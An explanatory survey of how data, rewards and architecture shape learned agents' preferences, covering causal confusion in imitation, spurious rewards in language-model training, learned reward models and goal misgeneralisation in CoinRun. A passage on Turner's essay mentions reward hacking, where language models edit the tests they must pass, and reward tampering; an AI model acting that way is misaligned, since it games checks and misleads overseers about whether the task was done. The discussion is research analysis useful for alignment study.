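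He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, trained a diffusion policy on 30 demonstrations of a robot arm grasping a cup, each with the cup in a different position, and left a square in the middle of the workspace empty. They then placed the cup between the trained positions, moved it through the empty square and out of the fixed camera's view, and added distractions that included pictures of a cat and a dog. In every case the policy almost exactly reproduced one of the recorded movement sequences. With unfamiliar images, it tended to reproduce the same one or two sequences.

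Even when the network was shown a picture of a cat, its movements came from the demonstrations, but how it compared images determined which movement it produced. He and colleagues limit their conclusion to small datasets. In a toy version of the problem, a large network memorised 20 points on the outline of a star but learned the whole outline from 100,000.

An imitator's mistakes can lead it into situations the demonstrator never faced, where further mistakes are more likely. Researchers use the term "distributional shift" for this mismatch between the situations the demonstrator faced and those the agent faces. If an imitator makes a mistake on one step in a hundred, it has a 63% chance of making at least one within a hundred steps. In DAgger, a common remedy, the imitator acts, the expert says what to do in the situations it reaches, and the answers are added to the training data. Goal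 misgeneralisation is a different failure, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that giving an imitator more information about a situation can make it perform worse. In the paper's example, a network learns to drive from images that show both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. An identical network trained on images without the dashboard learns to brake for pedestrians.

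The training loss hardly discourages an agent from using the brake light to decide when to brake. For example, a hypothetical recording of 1,000 driving frames might contain five stretches of braking, each 20 frames long. The rule "brake if the light is already on" is wrong only in the first frame of each stretch and the first frame after it, so it is right in 99% of frames. On the road, an agent following this rule starts with the light off, so it never brakes.

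De Haan and colleagues tested how seeing the expert's previous action affects an imitator, using two simulated control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games. For each task they trained two imitators with the same architecture on the same demonstrations. One also saw the expert's previous action, which appeared in the games as a number in the corner of the screen. The other saw random noise in place of that action in the control tasks, and the unaltered screen in the games. The imitator that didn't see the previous action earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while the one that did needed many more demonstrations or failed completely.

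Both imitators predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. In Pong, the one with the extra information predicted them better but played worse, so a developer choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the worse player. De Haan and colleagues also cite driving experiments by Wang and colleagues, in which an imitator that saw the car's past path predicted the demonstrations better but averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 without the path. The collision counts alone are weak evidence because they varied widely (±5.72 and ±2.55), but the imitator with the path also needed more than twice as many interventions.

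The demonstrations did not show which inputs mattered. In MountainCar, the irrelevant input shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's action, while one of the two real causes shared only 0.377 bits. A standard method for inferring causes from passive data checks whether an input still carries information about the action once the previous situation and action are known. All three inputs looked irrelevant by this test, because the previous situation and action largely determine what comes next.

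De Haan and colleagues proposed a two-stage remedy. With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They first trained a single network to learn a policy for every set, by hiding a random set of inputs each time and including in the network's input which ones were hidden. They then chose among these policies with evidence from outside the recordings, either by running the policies and comparing total rewards or by asking the expert what to do in the situations where the policies' actions differed most. They used linear regression to estimate how much each input contributed, so they did not have to test every set.

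In MountainCar and Hopper, both versions of the method identified the true causes, and running the policies took only tens of episodes. In the games, de Haan and colleagues first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers. Running the policies then removed the harm in Pong and UpNDown, but querying the expert did not work. The method also depends on inputs that separate causes from by-products. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's inputs together, the average reward fell from −137 to −145 with policy runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

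### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Later work has made the 2019 result look less general. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, measured how well each action could be predicted from the one before it, both in demonstrations and in the imitators' own rollouts. On three simulated robot tasks, older imitators trained by regression repeated themselves more than the expert did, as the brake-light example would suggest. In diffusion policies, however, the link between successive actions was some 10 to 100 times weaker than the expert's. Training these policies to predict past actions as well as future ones restored the link and raised their success rates.

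Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained nearly 200 policies to find out when a longer history harms performance. It did not on a simple lifting task, whatever the amount of data. On two harder tasks that needed no memory, performance fell with small datasets, but the drop shrank as they added demonstrations. One common transformer design performed badly where another network did not, so the harm depended on the architecture as well as the data. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to overfitting, and note that nobody has rigorously established how far causal confusion applies to diffusion policies. By contrast, *BPP* (2026) reports that adding history often hurts performance, and that imitators can rely on irrelevant patterns in time even when they do not copy past actions.

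The clearest recent case of extra information doing harm comes from Zhao and colleagues. They fine-tuned a robot policy to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 cm high, then changed the height of the table. Some versions received readings of the robot's own position as well as camera images. The table gives successes out of 30, all with the same type of wrist camera:

| Position readings | 72 cm | 80 cm (as in training) | 90 cm |
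|---|---|---|---|
| Included | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Included, but shifted to match the table | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Included, with random noise added to the height | 24 | 30 | 11 |
| Left out | 30 | 30 | 17 |

Shifting the position readings restored perfect performance, which shows that the policy had tied its movements to absolute height. Leaving the readings out removed most of the problem. These trials do not show how much the result would vary between seeds. They also do not show that position readings are harmful in general. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) still lists whether they help, and on which tasks, as an open question.

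Robots that follow spoken or written instructions can learn a similar shortcut. *APT* (2026) proves that ignoring the instruction raises the lowest achievable loss by no more than the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the robot has seen the image. If a certain kitchen scene comes with "pick up the cup" 99 times in 100 and "open the drawer" once, that uncertainty is only 0.08 bits, so ignoring the instruction there barely raises the loss. *APT* also claims that training tends to find this shortcut because it is simple, but the proof does not establish that. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes robot policies that follow the visual cue when it conflicts with the instruction, while *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes policies that follow the instruction despite what the camera shows.

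Some remedies for causal confusion change the data. In a *CUPID* (2025) experiment, a robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book was stacked on top of it. The demonstrations contained both movements equally often, but each occurred mostly with one background colour. After the researchers filtered out demonstrations that paired the horizontal pull with a white background, the policy succeeded 84% of the time against that background. Other remedies change what the network attends to. *GABRIL* (2025) does this using recordings of where people look. Outside imitation, causal confusion also affects rewards learned from people's comparisons, as *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) recounts.

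### When the demonstrator sees more than the imitator

The driver's camera showed the pedestrian, so the imitator could in principle have learned the right rule. In other cases, the recording doesn't include the cause of the demonstrator's choice.

For example, a commuter might listen to the traffic report before choosing between a western road, an eastern road and a slower road through town. On ten days the western road is clear and the eastern one blocked, and on ten days it is the other way round. The imitator learns from silent video that looks the same every day.

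| | West | Town | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuter's choices, western road clear | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Commuter's choices, eastern road clear | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| All 20 days | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Imitator's probabilities | 30% | 40% | 30% |

The imitator copies the commuter's overall frequencies exactly, but its ranking differs from the commuter's on all 20 days. It prefers the town road, which the commuter never ranked first. It also takes a blocked road 30% of the time, which the commuter never did. Recording another thousand days would only make the imitator's frequencies more precise. Adding the sound would let it match the commuter on both kinds of day.

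The data caused this preference, even though the demonstrator did not have it. Predicting an imitator's preferences therefore requires considering what the demonstrator knew as well as what it did.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) both treat the hazard on the road as a hidden confounder that makes the driver brake and also turns on the brake light.

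### An agent's own actions as evidence

Hidden information causes a second error once the imitator starts to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens that box. An imitator without this knowledge opens each box with probability 0.5, because the prize is equally likely to be in either.

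In the recordings, whoever opens box 1 finds the prize there. If the imitator opens box 1 and then updates its predictions as though the demonstrator had chosen the box, it predicts a prize with certainty. It would have done the same after opening box 2. The correct probability is 0.5, because the imitator chose at random. In Pearl's notation, P(prize | box 1) is 1, but P(prize | do(box 1)) is 0.5.

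Over many rounds the error can reinforce itself. Ortega and colleagues model a demonstrator at five slot machines who picks the best one with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An imitator that does not know which is best starts by giving each a 20% chance. Say it tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the choice as the demonstrator's, Bayes' rule gives the chance that machine 3 is best as

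(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 33%

Machine 3 now looks better despite the loss, because the imitator treats its own choice as an expert's, and that evidence outweighs the missing payout. If the imitator treats the choice as its own, the factors 0.6 and 0.1 drop out, and the chance that machine 3 is best falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75), or about 8%. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. When the imitator treated its choices as an expert's, only one run settled on the best machine, and the other two mostly repeated a worse one. When it treated them as its own, all three runs ended up mostly choosing the best machine. Six runs are only an illustration, but the calculation shows why the results differ.

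A language model can make the same mistake when it continues a conversation that contains its own earlier replies. If it guessed that cheeseburgers are on the menu, it may later treat that guess as a statement from someone who had read the menu.

Ortega and colleagues solve this by letting the learner act during training, then having an expert who knows the hidden fact show what they would have done at that point. The procedure resembles DAgger but serves a different purpose. DAgger matters less as the imitator gets better at predicting the expert, but better predictions and more data do not remove the error from hidden information. Recordings alone generally cannot correct this error without further assumptions about what was hidden. The error shrinks when the agent's observations reveal most of the hidden information.

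### Learning to experiment from recordings

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that an imitator trained only on recordings can learn how to discover causes. Their main task had five variables, A to E, with new causal links between them in every episode. The agent could first set each variable in turn and watch what happened to the others. It then had to make one of them as large as possible. The training data were recordings of an expert that experimented on every variable and used the results to choose the best action.

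In training, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test, D was the strongest influence on E, and the agent had to maximise E. Across five seeds, the agents earned close to the highest possible reward. Their choices matched the best strategy more often than simpler rules, such as repeating the experiment that had given the highest value or relying on correlations. They had come to prefer setting D in order to raise E, though no demonstration had shown that this worked.

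The difference in training data may explain why this result seems to conflict with that of the robot that replayed its nearest demonstration. The robot had 30 recordings, while these agents never saw the same episode twice. Lampinen and colleagues also varied the number of different causal structures in the training data. The agents generalised well with 1,277 structures, less well with 428, and poorly with 195. They also needed to experiment during the test. Their performance fell sharply when the researchers removed that phase or let them only watch the variables change.

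The slot-machine error does not arise here because the expert did not know the causal links in advance and chose its experiments without reference to them. Its later actions depended on results that were in the recordings. The agent's own experiments therefore gave it no false evidence about a hidden fact, and it learned from their results what the expert would have known. This would not hold for recordings of an expert who knew the links from the start and went straight to the best action.

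In a harder task, the agents saw images of objects and had to find out whether an odd colour, shape or texture earned the reward. They learned this much better when they also had to predict written explanations of the results. In a related experiment, the rewarded object was always unique in all three respects, so the demonstrated choices did not favour any one feature. The explanations determined which feature the agents came to prefer. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later tended to choose the object with the odd shape, and those given explanations about colour or texture tended to choose by that feature.

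Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights and no fine-tuning, could do a text version of the task when its prompt included four worked examples. It succeeded on a kind of feature that was never the right answer in those examples, but only if they included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. It also did worse when the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer. This was especially true when texture was the feature that was never the answer. The expert always tried texture last, so none of the examples showed an experiment on it.

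## How rewards and experience shape a reinforcement learner's choices

A reinforcement learner's preferences depend on which actions it happens to try and how developers reward them, whereas an imitator learns from a fixed set of recordings.

### One update on two actions

Suppose an agent can choose A or B and keeps a score for each, which the softmax formula (at a temperature of 1) turns into probabilities. Both scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, lets the agent act and then changes each score by

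learning rate × reward × slope of ln π(chosen action)

The slope measures how quickly the log-probability of the chosen action rises with that score. If the agent chose A, the slope is 1 − π(A) for A's score and −π(B) for B's, or 0.5 and −0.5 here. With a learning rate of 1 and a reward of 1, A's score rises to 0.5 and B's falls to −0.5. The difference between the scores is now 1, so the probability of A is σ(1), or about 0.73.

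The update made B less likely even though the agent had learned nothing about B. If A earns a reward of 1 and B would have earned 10, about one agent in six will still choose A ten times in a row, and will then choose B less than 5% of the time. The larger reward can't influence these agents until they try B.

If both actions instead earn 1 every time, the reward function gives no reason to prefer either. An agent still moves to a 73% probability of choosing whichever action it happens to try first. About a third of agents will make the same choice in all of their first ten trials, which raises the probability of that choice to 95%. Two agents with the same code and reward function can therefore develop strong, opposite preferences because they had different experience.

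On average, a lead for one action neither grows nor shrinks. An agent at 73% for A will probably choose A again, which widens the gap between the scores by only 0.54. Choosing B would narrow the gap by 1.46, because the update is larger for a less likely action. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel exactly. Individual agents come to favour one action or the other, but the average share of A across many seeds stays at one half. The average therefore does not show the change in individual agents, just as it did not for the ten agents that split evenly between L and R.

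Most practical algorithms subtract a baseline from the reward, usually an estimate of the reward the agent would have received anyway. With a baseline of 1, the two equally rewarded actions produce no update, so the accidental preferences don't form. The baseline also stops A from becoming more likely at B's expense before the agent has tried B.

### Experience that depends on the policy

With a baseline, the agent's learning still depends on its experience. Its choices determine its next training data, which makes it more likely to correct some mistakes than others.

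In a simple example, an agent tries two actions once each, then always picks the one with the higher average reward so far. Action A always gives a reward of 0.5. Action B gives 1 four times out of five and otherwise 0, so its true average is 0.8. One agent in five gets 0 from its first try at B and never chooses it again. An agent that overestimated B would keep choosing it, and its estimate would fall towards 0.8, so overestimates tend to get corrected, while underestimates can last forever. If the agents had instead learned from a fixed log of 1,000 tries at each action, nearly all of them would have ranked B first.

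Exploration reduces the problem but gives up some reward. One way to encourage it is the bonus for rarely tried actions described earlier. Because of the loop, when an experimenter changes the reward rule and retrains, the agent both sees different rewards for the same actions and takes different actions, so the measured effect combines the two. The loop also makes it harder to estimate the effect of a single rollout without retraining.

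### Reward changes that leave every ranking alone

Some changes to the reward rule cannot alter which action is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999 for a family of changes called potential-based shaping. The developer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for each move from s to s′. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for every step of delay. Over a rollout that passes through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra payments add up to

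[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term. Only −Φ(s₀) survives, provided that the rollout ends in a situation with zero potential or goes on for ever with γ below 1 and bounded potentials. The value of an action a in situation s therefore becomes

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

Since Φ(s) does not depend on a, shaping lowers every action's value in that situation by the same amount. At a junction with a potential of 2, where left has a value of 0.9 and right 0.81, the new values are −1.1 and −1.19, so left is still ahead by 0.09. The action probabilities of a softmax policy computed from these values also stay the same.

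A poorly designed bonus has no such guarantee. If a developer gives a maze agent a reward of 0.1 for every step towards the cross and no penalty for steps away from it, the agent can collect more reward by pacing back and forth than by reaching the cross. Potential-based shaping prevents this by subtracting the bonus when the agent moves away.

The proof concerns the true values of actions, so it does not guarantee that an agent still in training will behave the same way under both reward rules. In the two-action example without a baseline, a potential of 2 at the start changes the reward for either action from 1 to −1. The actions are still equally good, but if the agent tries A first, its probability of choosing A now falls to 27% instead of rising to 73%. This difference affects what the agent learns next.

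### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns from a log of situations, actions and rewards, and the agent gathers no experience of its own. The agent's choices therefore don't affect the data it learns from, so an experimenter can change the reward labels while keeping the situations and actions the same.

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on logged data with the true rewards and on copies in which every reward was zero, random or the negative of the true one. One task was Hopper, in which a simulated robot has to move forward as fast as possible without falling. Agents trained on the wrong rewards often performed much better than both the policy that had collected the data and an agent trained to imitate that policy. In some cases they beat agents trained on the true rewards.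 They also stayed upright for longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged that. The pattern held for five algorithms and dozens of datasets.

Agents trained offline can behave well even when their rewards are wrong, which Li and colleagues attribute to the combination of pessimistic algorithms and biased logs. Offline algorithms are pessimistic in that they assume the worst about actions and situations the logs do not cover. Otherwise they might favour an action merely because nobody had recorded how badly it turns out. The logs also tend to contain more sensible behaviour than alternatives to it, often because someone stopped recording when things went wrong.

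In the grid world, a key is worth +1 and lava is worth −1, and every recording that touched the lava stops there. In a hypothetical simplified version, each episode lasts ten steps, the lava recordings stop after step 3, and the algorithm scores each unrecorded step as −1. If the rewards are negated, touching the lava earns +1 but leaves seven unrecorded steps, for a total of −6. Reaching the key earns −1, but the recordings cover every step after it, so the total stays at −1. The agent therefore goes to the key, even though the negated reward is higher for the lava. In the original grid world, zero, random and negated rewards all produced the same policy, which reached the key, whereas an agent trained to imitate the recordings failed.

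Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the labelled reward among policies that stay within what the log covers over the long run. If all such policies are nearly optimal, the labels hardly matter. They assume that the log covers the situations and actions of an optimal policy, so the result does not guarantee good behaviour without that coverage. They also warn that a log can be biased against what its users want, in which case even correct labels may not help.

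The reward labels and the choice of what to record are both part of the training data, but in these experiments the labels had surprisingly little effect on the agents' preferences, while the choice of what to record had a large one. If someone restored the missing ends of the lava recordings in the simplified example, the agent with negated labels would head for the lava, because it would no longer expect the worst there. Wider coverage therefore makes an agent more sensitive to its labels, and Li and colleagues raise this as a reason to question the common advice to collect data as varied as possible. The algorithm matters too, since imitators trained on the same logs did worse. An offline agent's success with correct rewards doesn't by itself show that the rewards caused it, but training another agent on wrong rewards would help test that.

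### Random rewards and mathematics

Language models are a more contested example. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answer to a problem, such as one in mathematics, and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this, samples a group of responses to each problem, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

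Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, kept this procedure and changed what earned the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, and improved under every rule:

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
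| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

A model cannot learn which answers are right from rewards chosen by coin toss. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. If the rewards are independent of the responses, and no other training decision uses the correct answers, replacing the correct answers with any others would leave the distribution of training runs unchanged.

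The random rewards did change what the model preferred to do. Before training, 65% of its responses contained Python code, although it could not run the code and had to guess the output. After training on random rewards, the share reached 95.6%. Responses with code were right much more often than those without. Shao and colleagues also tested the habit's effect on accuracy by intervention. When they made the model begin by stating that it would use Python, its accuracy rose by 15.0 points without any training. When they rewarded correctly formatted answers only if they contained no Python, the format reward no longer improved accuracy.

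Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose relative, used code in 92.2% of responses but did worse when it did, and the same opening sentence lowered its score by 19.4 points. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random or incorrect rewards and sometimes got worse. These results fit elicitation, in which training brings out a disposition the model already had rather than teaching a new one.

With correct rewards, by contrast, the share of code rose at first and then fell as the model became more accurate in ordinary language. The content of the labels therefore influenced whether the model ended up preferring code or ordinary language, even though random labels produced a large part of the gain in accuracy.

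#### Why a coin toss might help

Random rewards raise and lower the probability of a response equally on average, so any consistent direction must come from something else. Shao and colleagues propose that it comes from the cap GRPO places on each update. With a typical cap of 20%, a fragment of text with a probability of 0.60 can rise to 0.72, but one with a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06. A random reward can therefore raise the probability of a response more if it was already likely. When Shao and colleagues removed the cap, they no longer saw reliable gains. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a simple choice problem without a language model. GRPO drifted towards the options that were more likely at the start, whereas plain REINFORCE did not.

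Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that the cap explains the gains. The cap affected at most 0.2% of text fragments for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and in their runs accuracy often rose without it and sometimes fell with it. The two groups' results may conflict less than they seem to, because Shao and colleagues report that uncapped runs with different seeds can improve or deteriorate by chance. A few runs could therefore show either a rise or a fall.

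Chen and colleagues instead attribute the gains to the strength of the model. Suppose GRPO samples 16 responses. Correct rewards would give the right responses 4 units of reinforcement in total if 8 are right, and 1.75 units if 14 are right. Random rewards lose all of this on average, so the loss is smaller in the second case only because there was less reinforcement to lose. Their formula for this loss explains why strong models fluctuate less under random rewards, but it does not by itself explain why they improve.

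#### The objection from leaked test problems

Another explanation is that the model's training data included the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test released after the Qwen model, neither model completed any problems. Qwen's pretraining text had evidently included many of the MATH-500 problems, and random rewards may have helped the model recall their answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise hypothesises that such rewards activate the retrieval of stored answers.

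Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no pretraining text could have contained. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards made training unstable without reliable gains, and inverted rewards quickly damaged performance. They also found that part of the original gain came from how the model was tested. The base model scored poorly with the official chat format, and much of the apparent learning only restored the score it got without that format.

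This is strong evidence that MATH-500 exaggerates how much random rewards improved Qwen, but it does not show that random rewards work only when problems have leaked. Chen and colleagues report similar gains in a version of Llama trained on another model's output, but they note that both its base model and the model it learned from showed signs of contamination on the same test, so this is weak evidence that leakage is unnecessary. Mao and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They trained snapshots of OLMo-2 on freshly generated arithmetic. In one snapshot, taken shortly after developers had switched the model to more carefully selected text, random rewards raised accuracy from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points. Most of that gain came from four of the eight runs, which reached between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve snapshots from that stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8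 points to that gain of 26.8.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, leaves open whether the explanation is the cap, leaked problems or model strength, partly because the studies differ in their prompts, settings and models.

#### Identical experience, different learners

Mao and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates an agent's experience from the agent. They took an OLMo-2 snapshot from the end of pretraining and the later snapshot just described. Each generated a set of responses, and both snapshots then trained on both sets, with identical random rewards. No learner could influence its own data. The table gives accuracy over 16 runs for each combination:

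| Responses from | Learner | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier snapshot | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier snapshot | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later snapshot | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later snapshot | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later snapshot gained about three times as much from its own responses as from the earlier snapshot's, and it gained more than the earlier snapshot from either set of responses. The same recorded experience can therefore have different effects depending on the starting weights, which are a product of earlier data.

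In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random fragments of text. When the prompt kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, one snapshot's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in its best run. When the entire prompt was random, accuracy never rose above 23%. The instruction, which is also training data, affected accuracy even without a problem to solve.

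The measured effect of a reward depends on what it is compared with. Training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points over no training, and correct rewards added another 7.7. Those 7.7 points are a better measure of what correct labels contributed on that test than the total gain. The gap between correct and random rewards is very different for models that gain little from random rewards, so no single figure describes the effect of correct labels. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* therefore recommends testing several model families and including runs with spurious rewards as controls.

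### Rewards learned from comparisons

Developers can rarely write down a reward for good conversation or gentle handling, so they often ask people which of two rollouts is better. They then fit a reward model, a network that scores each rollout, so that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts people's answers from the scores. The agent trains on these scores, so its preferences depend on the comparisons through two stages of learning. The reward model can also mistake a correlate for a cause, as the imitator did when it braked for the dashboard light.

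Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this with three simulated robot tasks. They generated the comparisons from a known true reward instead of asking people, so they could check what went wrong. With their largest datasets, of 52,326 comparisons each, the reward models agreed with held-out comparisons almost perfectly, but agents trained on them mostly failed:

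| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the reward model had learned to favour a lower signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, instead of a shorter distance between them. In front of the mouth, both rules rank a spoon 5 cm away above one 20 cm away. At 10 cm behind the mouth, the distance is 10 but the signed difference is −10, so the learned reward ranks this position above feeding the patient. None of the successful rollouts in the data had gone behind the head, so the comparisons did little to rule out the wrong rule. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the inside of the patient's head and beyond it.

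The reaching robot learned to fold its arm and spin. On the largest dataset, this policy scored 45.0 under the reward model but −42.7 under the true reward. A policy trained on the true reward scored 3.4 and −5.6, respectively. The reward model was therefore at fault, since reinforcement learning had succeeded in finding a policy that scored highly under it.

The data-gathering loop makes this failure worse. The reward model rarely made errors on rollouts like those it had learned from, but training moved the agent towards situations where the model overestimated the reward. The agent's next update then used experience from those situations. The reward model could have this problem and still be highly accurate on comparisons from the original data.

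More data of the same kind helped more in some tasks than in others. In the feeding task, success rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 60.3% with 52,326, while the scratching robot hardly improved. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the joint angles in the reaching task, helped much more. As in imitation, the network's inputs influenced which preference it learned from the same comparisons.

Human judgements can add a further error. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. If people consistently favour rollouts in which a robot picks up a key, a reward model may assign reward to having the key even where every door is open. The comparisons would then have caused the agent to prefer having keys, although the people who made them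 valued keys only for opening doors.

### Whether a trained agent pursues reward

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that it is often a mistake to predict a reinforcement learner's choices by asking what earns the most reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward. For example, a reward optimizer trained to eat pizza would rather get the reward without eating pizza than eat pizza without getting the reward.

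In REINFORCE, the reward multiplies an update to the network's weights. The network need not receive the reward as an input, and once its weights are fixed, it can act without any reward. A reward strengthens whatever computation led to the action. If a maze agent reached a red cross because part of its network responds to crosses, the update strengthens that response. The agent would start pursuing reward itself only if some computation about reward influenced its actions during training and those actions earned more reward. This could happen, but it does not follow from the definition of reinforcement learning. Only actions the agent takes can be rewarded, so an agent that never tampers with its own reward signal receives no reinforcement for tampering.

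The two equally rewarded actions are consistent with this account. Many agents came to prefer A although it earned no more than the other action, so higher reward can't explain their preference. The random-reward experiments are also consistent with it, because updates strengthened existing habits without any information about which were useful. These cases show that it can be impossible to infer a preference from the reward function, but they don't show that agents never pursue reward.

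The most important reply concerns which algorithms the essay's claim covers, and Turner accepted part of it. A note added to the essay in September 2023 limits it to model-free policy-gradient algorithms such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy without learning to predict what the world will do next. The discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* recounts an objection by the writer known as gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. For example, an agent that plans may predict the reward from several courses of action and pick the one with the highest.

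Replacing the reward function after training would distinguish the two kinds of agent. It would immediately change the choices of a planner that uses an explicit reward function for each decision, but not those of a frozen policy trained by REINFORCE. The reward is a cause of both agents' preferences, but it affected the frozen policy only through training.

It is harder to tell whether language models seek reward. Developers commonly train them with policy-gradient algorithms, so Turner's note applies to them. Critics answer that a model able to reason about how it will be graded can also plan to get a good grade, and they point to reward hacking, in which models satisfy a faulty check without doing the task. But reward hacking alone does not show that a model seeks reward. A model that earned reward in training by editing the tests its program had to pass may have learned to seek reward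 or simply to edit tests. Telling these apart requires observing what the model does when it correctly predicts that editing the tests will earn no reward.

Some of the dispute is about words, because Turner's claim is about the policy and many of the objections are about the algorithm. The algorithm adjusts the weights to increase reward, but the resulting policy can pursue something else. The feeding robot's training, for example, maximised a learned score, while the policy only moved a spoon. Predicting action preferences means predicting what the policy will do, and its training rewards help with this only when combined with a record of what the agent was doing when it received them.

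## When the training data fit more than one preference

Even a complete record of an agent's actions and rewards can fit more than one preference, as with the red-cross agent. The training data underdetermine a preference when several preferences earn equal reward in every training situation and lead to different actions only out of distribution, in situations unlike those in the data.

Training data can fit more than one preference, just as the equation x + y = 2 has more than one solution. For example, x can be 0, 1 or 2. A second equation would narrow the solutions to one, and so would a tendency to pick equal numbers. A learning algorithm has to produce one policy, so the architecture, the algorithm, the starting weights or the random seed must determine whatever the data leave open.

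### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on these levels with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

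This was a case of goal misgeneralisation. An agent that fell into the first pit would also have missed the coin, but because it lacked skill. Langosco and colleagues' reward was correct in every level, so fixing the reward rule would not have helped.

Counting the coins collected would have hidden the result, because the coin often lies in the agent's path. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A script that chose randomly among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come entirely from the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

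Langosco and colleagues also changed the training data, training a series of agents with the coin placed at random in some share of the levels. Randomizing just 2% of the levels made the agents miss the coin far less often, and larger shares helped more. Another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of every level, and its agent learned to collect coins anywhere. Both changes kept the reward the same and only added levels in which running right differed from collecting the coin.

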